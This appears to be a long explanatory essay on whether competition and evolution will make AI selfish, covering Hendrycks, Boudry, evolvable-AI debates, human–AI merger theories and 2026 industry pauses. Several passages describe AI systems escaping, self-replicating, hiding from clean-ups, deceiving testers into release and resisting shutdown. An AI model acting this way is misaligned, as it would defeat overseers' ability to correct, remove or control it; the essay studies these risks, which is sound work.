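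where *w̄* is the average number of descendants and Δ*z* is the difference between a system and its descendants. The first term measures selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures changes that happen during copying. In animals it is often small, because mutations have no goal. In AI it can be large, because developers retrain a model before they release the next version. If selection lowered average reliability by 2 points per generation and retraining raised it by 3, reliability would still rise by 1.

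### From competition to selfish behaviour

Hendrycks's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and states compete, and those that use the most effective AI systems gain on the rest.
2. This competition acts on AI systems as natural selection, and it may outweigh people's efforts to make them safe.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, except under special conditions that will not hold between AI and people.
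4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably act against human interests.

To illustrate the effect of competition, he describes a company that gives an AI system detailed instructions for its advertisements. After a successful year, the company finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. Later it may let the system use its bank account and hire staff, because companies that check every step fall behind. Competition could weaken rules in the same way. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to do worse whenever breaking the law would help.

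Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. People could inspect the explicit rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, but developers switched to neural networks, which are harder to inspect, because they performed better. This shows that companies will accept systems they understand less well if they perform better, but not that the newer systems were more selfish.

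Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the behaviour spreads even though the lion doesn't intend it to. In the same sense, a program that takes over someone's job can be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, applies the word to AI systems that help people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. A definition this broad would arguably also cover a tractor that put farm workers out of a job. Many AI systems could therefore be selfish in this sense without motives of their own.

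Selection can also favour altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that this would help people. Under the standard rule for helping relatives, a gene for helping spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how much the relative gains and *c* is how much the helper loses. For identical copies of a program *r* would be 1, and for a program and a person it would be about 0, so AI systems might evolve to help one another but not people. Exchanging favours works only while people have something to offer. Competition between groups would favour groups that include people only if the people made those groups more effective.

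These are good reasons not to expect blind selection to make AI kind to people. But most AI systems have not been subject to blind selection, because people have chosen which ones to keep.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI meets the conditions for selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants survive.

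The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use a framework by Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One dimension is the accuracy of copying. When cells copy DNA, they make about one error per 100,000 letters, and repair reduces this to about one in ten billion or fewer. The errors that remain are an important source of new variation. Exact copies of an AI model supply none, so the variation has to come from elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether it would come from copying errors or from designers.

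Selection works best when small changes have small effects, because a population can then improve gradually. But engineers can replace a whole design at once, because they have some idea of what the new one will do.

Reproduction also varies in how much it depends on specialised parts. In most animals, only egg and sperm cells pass anything on to offspring, whereas a developer can base a new model on any copy of an old one.

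How much an individual's success depends on its own traits can also vary. Selection can't improve a population much if the winners are merely lucky. A model might spread because its maker has the largest sales force, much as Internet Explorer benefited from Microsoft's monopoly.

Animals inherit their genes mostly from their parents, so their lineages form a branching tree. AI companies constantly borrow from one another, so AI lineages merge as well as branch. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing weakens natural selection, but bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, and they evolve antibiotic resistance effectively.

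The most important dimension is whether anyone directs the process. Nobody directs evolution in the wild, whereas AI developers choose both which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. Likewise, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. OpenAI also acted like a breeder when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it considered unsafe.

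Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Evolutionary algorithms are also a form of breeding, because people choose the selection criteria. For this reason, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments with evolving robots as models of artificial rather than natural selection.

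An intelligent system might work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do so only if it already had selfish aims, so deception can't explain where those aims came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation needs selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This fairly answers the claim that selection creates selfish aims. But if training produced such aims in some other way, breeders who judge only by behaviour might mistakenly keep the systems that have them.

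### Would buyers choose safe systems?

AI developers answer to a market, so what customers want may matter more than the developers' own wish for docile AI. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has often made technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because customers valued safety and partly because governments regulated it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, exposure of the airline's security failures led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early fears that competing suppliers would cut corners.

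They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system can cause many kinds of harm, and its designers have a poor understanding of how it works. Breeders before modern genetics also had a poor understanding of the plants they bred, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. But they still chose which plants to keep, so their ignorance did not make selection blind.

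The comparison with airlines is most convincing where an AI system would harm the people who pay for it. Air passengers pay for safety because they would die in a crash. But a company whose AI deceives people other than its customers may profit from the deception. In such cases, the pressure to make AI safe would have to come from regulation and liability instead of from customers.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had given a string of verbal arguments where a formal model was needed. He asked for a model that assumes people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to assume that people can use contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do when they can't watch an employee's every move. Cowen added that people might stop investing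 in an AI system that did no work at all.

His point about pleasing people is the stronger of the two. A contract gives an AI system an incentive only if the system values the payment or fears losing the job, and it's not clear that current systems do either. But Cowen was right to ask for a model, because the outcome depends on how fast different systems spread, which Hendrycks does not estimate.

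### A model with two variants

Suppose there are 500 copies each of two AI systems. The helpful one does what users ask and is easy to remove. The clinging one is less useful but harder to remove. If users control the copying and prefer the helpful system, each of its copies might leave 1.1 copies in the next round, against 1.0 for the clinging system. If the helpful system's share is *p*, its share in the next round is

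1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*))

After one round there are 550 helpful copies and 500 clinging ones, so the helpful share is 52.4%.

Now suppose selection favors systems that spread, whether or not they are useful. The clinging system installs itself on new computers and survives attempts to delete it, so it leaves 1.1 copies per round, while the helpful system leaves 1.0. The table shows the helpful system's share in each case.

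| Rounds | Users reward helpfulness | Spread rewarded regardless of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| 20 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

A small advantage is enough for either system to take over almost completely. Neither system has to want anything, and neither becomes more intelligent.

Real cases could fall in between. If each round users make 1.1 copies of the helpful system and 1.0 of the clinging one, the clinging system's share of the population grows once it adds more than 0.1 copies of itself per round. At 0.15, its share would rise from 1% to half in just over 100 rounds. That would take about a century if a round were a yearly product release, but about three and a half months if the system copied itself every day.

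Retraining, which the model leaves out, could make the clinging system easier to remove. The model also assumes that users can tell which system is helpful. If they mistake flattery for good advice, their choices will spread systems that flatter.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments and human control erodes.

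The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Parasites, which used other programs to reproduce, appeared next, followed by parasites of those parasites and defences against them. Some programs later evolved to cooperate.

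Most AI development is still much closer to breeding than to natural selection. The disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that takes a programming agent from a collection, has a language model write a new version, and tests it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people wrote the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He seems right about this, since an agent that spread well but programmed badly would fail the tests.

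But even breeding could become harder to control. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not help the animals escape. Developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, and people control other species because they have more of it. Boudry answers that chess computers are now far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but a chess program can only move pieces, so it is a poor guide to agents that write software and use the internet.

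AI could also evolve faster than animals. Developers can copy whatever a model has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he got from his work. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, evolvable AI could therefore inherit acquired traits, and it could improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. It could also add ready-made parts, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to bacteria getting genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model, for example, might predict which abilities it needed to survive, then find code for them and add it to itself.

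Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system have escaped and 100 of them are good at hiding. A clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving 99 ordinary and 50 hidden. This raises the hidden share from 1% to about a third, and a second clean-up would raise it to about 96%. But only about 26 copies would then remain, so the clean-ups would fail only if the survivors had time to multiply.

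Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape at some point, and he accepts that they would be hard to eliminate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the escaped ones. He doubts that this would threaten humanity, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But that argument assumes the parasite needs its host, and AI would need people only as long as they supplied its electricity and computers.

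The two sides also disagree about who does the selecting. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy and change it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Even if the company selected for obedience, a website might select for keeping users' attention and a criminal for attacking computers. Boudry points out that ordinary people also bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are unlikely to produce a single type. He rightly adds that harm from AI bred by criminals comes from human intentions, but those intentions can start a process that people can't stop, for instance if a criminal releases a program that copies itself.

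In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (July 2026) cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They said that this was not yet a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible. A break-in such as the one at Hugging Face would count as evolution only if the agents also left modified copies that went on making more copies.

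Müller and colleagues mainly propose that people keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. They think the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that excessive caution can also lead to deaths. In his example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so he and Müller's team disagree less about practice than about theory.

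A ban would need a test for when a system has become able to evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable limits that account for the whole system around a model. One useful measure would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes without permission before someone removes it. If that number stays below one, the population will die out. Researchers could measure it in a sealed environment, but *Evolving AI* (2026) asks whether a deceptive system might trick its testers into releasing it.

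### Motives and intelligence

Selection favours whatever behaviour increases copying under the conditions a system faces. While people control the copying, it favours pleasing the people who choose which systems to copy, which can include flattering them. If systems copied themselves freely, selection would favour evading attempts to remove them and taking over computers. They could evolve these behaviours without a desire to survive, as viruses do.

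Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved animals from the narrow goals people program into machines. He argues that a language model's deception isn't aimed at its own interests, because its future spread doesn't depend on deceiving anyone once it is in use. But during training and testing, developers keep behaviour they approve of, so a habit of fooling them could persist without any drive behind it.

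Selection can produce cooperation as well as selfishness. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that robots with simple, randomly mutating neural networks evolved cooperation and even altruism within a few hundred generations. They also evolved sophisticated strategies for hunting and escape. Boudry expects a desire for dominance to arise only if someone programs it or after thousands of generations of blind selection. The robot results are a reason to doubt that complex behaviour always takes so long, though people designed the experiments.

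AI could come to protect itself even without selection. Staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might resist being switched off simply to finish a task. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside, and their case against Hendrycks doesn't refute it.

Selection by itself does not predict greater intelligence. The first programs to spread in Tierra were shorter than the original, and the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain. Greater intelligence requires more resources in AI, as it does in animals. If each copy of a model needs ten times as much memory as a copy of a simpler rival, the model has to obtain ten times as much memory in total to leave as many copies.

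AI systems are becoming more capable mainly because developers and customers want them to. If people lost control of how these systems are copied, the pressure towards capability could weaken, and simple systems that spread quickly might outcompete more capable ones. Such systems could take over the computers and electricity that people depend on, and human dominance of reasoning might then end without any better reasoner replacing it.

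## Would machines replace humans or merge with them?

AI systems that copied themselves freely would compete with people for electricity and computers. But competitors can become partners. At least once in the history of life, two microbes that reproduced separately became one organism, and some biologists think humans and AI could merge similarly. The idea is coherent, but people and AI systems still reproduce independently, and even a merger would not guarantee that humans remained part of what it produced.

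### When two organisms become one

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the theory of major transitions in 1995. According to Mills and colleagues, they were mainly describing changes in how living things store and transmit information. The two biologists also noted that entities that could reproduce on their own before a transition could do so afterwards only as parts of something larger.

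The usual example is the origin of complex cells, such as those of animals and plants. Around two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a microbe from a different branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. They have since lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, while free-living bacteria usually have well over a thousand. Mitochondria can now multiply only inside a cell, and they are divided between its daughter cells when it splits. If a mitochondrion copied itself in a way that harmed the cell, its copies might outnumber the others for a while, but cells full of them would leave fewer descendants.

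*A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) gives two signs that a transition is complete: the parts can reproduce only within the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. Real organisms don't quite meet this standard, since cancer cells still multiply at the body's expense. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) lists arrangements that keep the parts' interests aligned, such as policing and bottlenecks. The single fertilised egg from which an animal grows is a bottleneck, so the animal's cells share nearly all their genes and have little to gain by competing.

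Selection on groups can override selection on their members even when the members have no tendency to cooperate. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with red and green bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent protein. The experimenters put equal numbers of each into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the communities and started two new ones from each, each with about 100 cells. When they picked the 30 at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both kinds survived.

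The bacterial communities could not reproduce by themselves, so the experimenters did it for them. Rainey calls this kind of outside help a scaffold, and he thinks scaffolds sometimes occur in nature. Suppose mats of bacteria grow around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks, cells from another colonise the empty reed, so the second mat has in effect reproduced. Rainey expects groups under such conditions to evolve their own ways of reproducing and eventually stop needing the scaffold.

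### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg applied this theory to people in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a 2025 opinion piece in the journal PNAS. They imagine an AI spread through institutions worldwide. It would learn from people, influence what they do and probably modify its own code, but it would not copy itself. As people came to depend more on it, selection would begin to act on humans and AI together. In the extreme case, Rainey and Hochberg suggest, the AI would coordinate human memory, behaviour and decisions, while humans supplied energy, bodies and reproduction.

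The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs. AI already affects which partners people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can get. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. They also rely on it for memory and decisions, so they may come to find it difficult to manage without it.

These signs show that AI affects human lives, and it may well affect how many children people have. But the same is true of contraception and cities, and neither has merged with humans into a new organism. A single worldwide AI also creates a problem for the theory, because selection requires competing units. The blogger Deric Bownds takes the proposal to mean that cultures combined with different AI systems would compete, which would provide those units. But Rainey himself argued in 2023 that human societies don't produce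 offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. One society may replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

In earlier transitions, the parts lost the ability to live and reproduce alone. For humans, a comparable loss would mean being unable to earn a living, make decisions or raise children without the system. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the complexity and stability of the whole are little guide to how its parts would fare.

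### A partner that starts as a tool

Both partners in the complex cell were living organisms before they merged, whereas people made AI. Rainey addresses this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new part itself and then starts to inherit it.

Most things that lineages produce never lead to a new individual. A duplicated gene stays part of its cell. Every child learns a language and every society needs one, but languages persist only because people do. An earlier draft of the paper gives peroxisomes as a closer precedent. These small compartments in complex cells have no DNA and never lived independently. Cells build peroxisomes from their own proteins, pass them on when dividing, and have come to depend on them.

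Something a lineage produces can also become a separate lineage. One cancer, descended from the cells of a single dog, has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years and harms the dogs it infects. But such a lineage can also become useful to the group it came from. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, in the right conditions, help those groups reproduce, much as eggs and sperm do for animals.

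Rainey considers several ways in which AI might become part of human evolution.

| Form of AI | Does the AI reproduce? | Do children inherit it from their parents? | Could a new evolutionary individual result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting systems that serve large populations | No | No | Not by itself, though it changes how selection acts on people |
| AI lineages that evolve independently | Yes | Only if a stable partnership develops | Yes, if their reproduction becomes tied to that of humans |
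| AI that parents hand down | Yes, people copy it for each child | Yes | Yes; Rainey considers this the clearest case |

By this account, the worldwide AI described in the 2025 proposal would not normally count as a transition. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

The example of AI that parents hand down comes from Rainey's 2023 paper. Suppose the law required every child to receive a device loaded with the contents of the parents' devices. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and children would resemble their parents in both. If the AI affected how many children people had, selection would act on person and device together, even without brain implants. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He thinks a person's AI could matter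 more than a hammer, which people also depend on and hand down, because AI learns from its user and responds immediately. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what children receive to control them.

Unlike a merger of independent organisms, an autogenic transition would begin with one-sided dependence. AI already depends completely on people, who can still live without it. The change would be easy to miss because people would keep thinking of AI as a tool.

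Creating AI would not protect humans from ending up in the weaker position. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, an energy supplier with few genes of its own. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become the mitochondria of a larger individual. Rainey's view is much darker than Hochberg's, although both start from the same analogy.

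### Absorbed or replaced?

Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of major transitions, fears a worse outcome. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes him as warning that a new transition may come in which evolvable AI will "replace or at least dominate humans".

He and Rainey use "major transition" in different senses. Rainey's theory covers only changes that produce a new individual. The last of the eight transitions on the original 1995 list is the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Critics object that no independent organisms became parts of a new individual, but the change meets the older definition because language is a new way of transmitting information. AI that evolved by itself could also meet that definition, without absorbing anyone.

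Whether AI absorbed people or replaced them would depend largely on what it needed from them. Mitochondria have survived because nearly all complex cells need them. But in 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, has none. Its ancestors had them, but it now gets energy in another way and uses genes from bacteria for the other essential job mitochondria do. Today's AI still depends on people for chips and electricity, but if robots could supply these more cheaply, a merged system might eventually lose its human part.

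*Instrumental succession* (2026) describes a gradual transfer of agency from people to AI. Like Boudry, it warns against assuming that AI will behave like an evolved organism, a fair caution for both Szathmáry and Rainey. People could hand over their decisions to systems that never compete with them for survival or form a joint lineage with them.

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas is more optimistic. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that life and intelligence have grown mainly by combination, as simpler units joined to form larger ones that could do more. In one of his experiments, a computer started with thousands of short programs, each a random string of symbols. It repeatedly joined two of them end to end, ran the combined program, which could rewrite itself, and split it in two. After millions of repetitions, programs that copied themselves appeared and spread.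 This could happen even without random mutations, which supports his view that combination matters more than people usually think. He sees human intelligence as already collective, and AI as an extension of it.

He is right that no individual human built modern science and that AI draws heavily on human culture, but combination and replacement can happen together. The self-copying programs in his experiment spread by overwriting the others, so most of the original programs disappeared.

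### A map of possible minds

A human–AI combination would be hard to place on a scale that runs from mice through people to something cleverer. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) replace that scale with three maps. The first covers living things without neurons, such as slime moulds. The second covers animals with nervous systems together with robots and AI, and the third covers human–machine pairs.

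The map of animals and machines has separate axes for computation, interaction between individuals, and agency. An ant colony is high on interaction even though each ant can do little. AI systems are high on computation and low on agency, which here means a system's ability to keep itself in existence. Solé and colleagues express it as

𝒜 = |∂*J*/∂π|

where π is the system's way of choosing actions and *J* is how far it can expect to stay from breaking down over some period. A mouse has high agency because one bad choice can kill it. A chess program has almost none, because it will still be there tomorrow whether it wins or loses.

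A successor could therefore surpass humans in one direction and remain far below them in another. It could also occupy one of the large empty regions on the maps. Solé and colleagues think these gaps reflect accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of current design, but the maps can't show which explanation applies to a given gap. If a gap is an accident of evolution, engineers may be able to build a mind that fills it.

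The maps are rough. Solé and colleagues placed the systems relative to one another without a measured scale, and they describe the axes of the human–AI map in two different ways. A low agency score also doesn't guarantee safety. A system that planned far better than people but did nothing to prevent its own deletion would score close to zero, yet it could still determine what happened to people.

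In the closest partnerships on the human–AI map, person and machine share perception and decisions. Some of these work well because the person can still notice and correct mistakes. In others, which Solé and colleagues call "humanbots", the person has lost that ability, perhaps through isolation or attachment to a chatbot that always agrees. Solé and colleagues don't expect close partnerships to become stable individuals automatically, since that would require ways to align the partners' interests and suppress conflict.

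Two partners could also become a single evolutionary individual without becoming one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of partnership. A navigation system remains an outside aid, even if its user would be lost without it. At the highest level, a person and an AI would share a memory of events that both could revise and use in many kinds of task. Shi concludes that nobody has shown that such a partnership exists.

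### Do humans and AI reproduce together?

Rainey's test for a transition is whether the human–AI combination has parents and offspring of its own. At present it doesn't, because people can have children without AI, and companies copy a model because customers pay for it, regardless of how many children those customers have. Millions of unrelated people use the same model, and their children can choose another.

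Even AI systems that parents routinely handed down would hardly be hereditary if people often switched systems. Suppose each person had a 20% chance every year of replacing the family's system with an unrelated one. After a human generation of 28 years, only 0.8^28, or about 0.2%, would still have the original. For half of them to keep it, no more than about 2.5% could switch each year. Mitochondria, by contrast, pass from mother to child almost without exception.

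In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" and expected dependence on the device to evolve rapidly. A government could impose the rule within a few years, but selection between families would be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take about 980 years. People could become dependent on AI much sooner, but through habit and redesign rather than selection between families.

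If human reproduction and the copying of AI systems became linked, researchers could detect it. Children's AI systems would resemble their parents' more than their neighbours', and differences between systems would predict how many grandchildren a family had. The number of copies of a system would also rise and fall with the number of children born to its users. The transition would be complete only when neither humans nor AI could reproduce without the other.

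Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system that others could copy. Each copy could recruit new staff and build a company like the first, and competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. He expects these companies to select and keep people who follow the AI's routines. One test would be whether a new company still resembled its parent after all the founding staff had left. The employees would still have their children outside the company, so humans would not have become parts of a new organism. But decisions could pass from people to AI much sooner this way than through any change that took human generations.

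## Is a more intelligent successor inevitable?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks humans must lose their dominant position to AI sooner or later. His argument makes a more intelligent successor fairly likely if competition continues and civilisation survives, but neither condition is certain.

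### Sutton's argument

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel from September 2025, Sutton made four claims:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation that could impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

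He concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". This is easier to defend than a claim that machines will soon replace everyone, because it has no date and includes people who have enhanced themselves. But it depends on all four claims being true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%.

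Sutton sees succession as part of a longer history, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things reproduce by copying, so parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. Sutton argues that once people understand it, they can design minds and change them much faster, and those minds can design others, perhaps without any copying.

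That describes a possible future better than present AI. Developers can copy a neural network exactly without understanding much of what it has learned, which by Sutton's own definition is closer to replication than to design. Copying would probably stay useful. In the same interview, he imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn different things and merges what they learn. He warned that the new knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that could take over the original. Designed minds that copied themselves would still be subject to natural selection, so they might change in ways that no designer chose.

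### Will researchers keep going?

Sutton's two claims about research are the easiest to accept, because they set no time limit. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, later lost to AlphaZero, so human level was not a natural stopping point in Go. Good ideas may become harder to find, as Thorstad argues, but slow progress could still go far beyond human ability unless the gains shrank towards nothing.

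Sutton thinks today's language models are the wrong starting point because they imitate people and can't keep learning from experience. The results of 2026 have weakened that objection, though models still do worse at work that needs judgment. In any case, his argument doesn't depend on which method succeeds.

It does depend on people wanting to continue. The historian of science Steven Dick gave a general reason to expect that they will in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), a paper about intelligence elsewhere in the universe. His Intelligence Principle holds that the growth of knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Individuals and societies try to learn more than their rivals because knowledge gives them an advantage. Dick expected any society that could raise intelligence to do so,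 "or fail to do so at its own peril". He thought AI would matter more than genetic engineering, which has to work with the structure of the human brain.

Dick's principle is an extrapolation of current trends, not a scientific law. He admits that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and in *The Postbiological Universe* (2006) he calls its outcome unpredictable. The trends he extrapolates mostly concern knowledge. By his own account, the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. People have known how to breed animals for thousands of years, yet no society has bred its members for intelligence over many generations. History therefore shows that people gather useful knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that they will always build minds better than their own.

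Dick's remark about peril also implies that a society can refuse, although it may then lose to one that doesn't. The principle is therefore a tendency, strong among rivals and weaker where they can agree on limits. Dick assumes that moral objections will lose their force over the long term. This assumption is hard to test, because he could always answer that a society that had held back needed more time.

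### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Sutton is right that there is no world government, but states can cooperate without one. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and countries have almost stopped producing the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. AI is a harder case because those chemicals had substitutes and nobody expected them to provide a military advantage.

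In 2026, leading AI companies began to slow some of their own work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

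On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours. Employees of leading AI companies also addressed the subject in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

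Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is voluntary. Trump opposes a slowdown, and NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

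Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without people, and control the pace of development. To control the pace, the law would bar companies from training or releasing a model above certain levels of ability until its safety had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research.

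The company had also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that over a hundred more employees were to follow.

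On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. Dick quotes a harsher version of this idea from 1966, when Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway wrote that people could avoid domination by intelligent machines only by keeping the machines well below human intelligence and regularly destroying them or wiping their memories.

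OpenAI's version needs a way to measure intelligence. The company suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten scores 10. The score is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models already predicted the next piece of text better than people did.

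### How much did the pauses achieve?

The delays so far are short. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The six-week pause is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, and that the company kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November.

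Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

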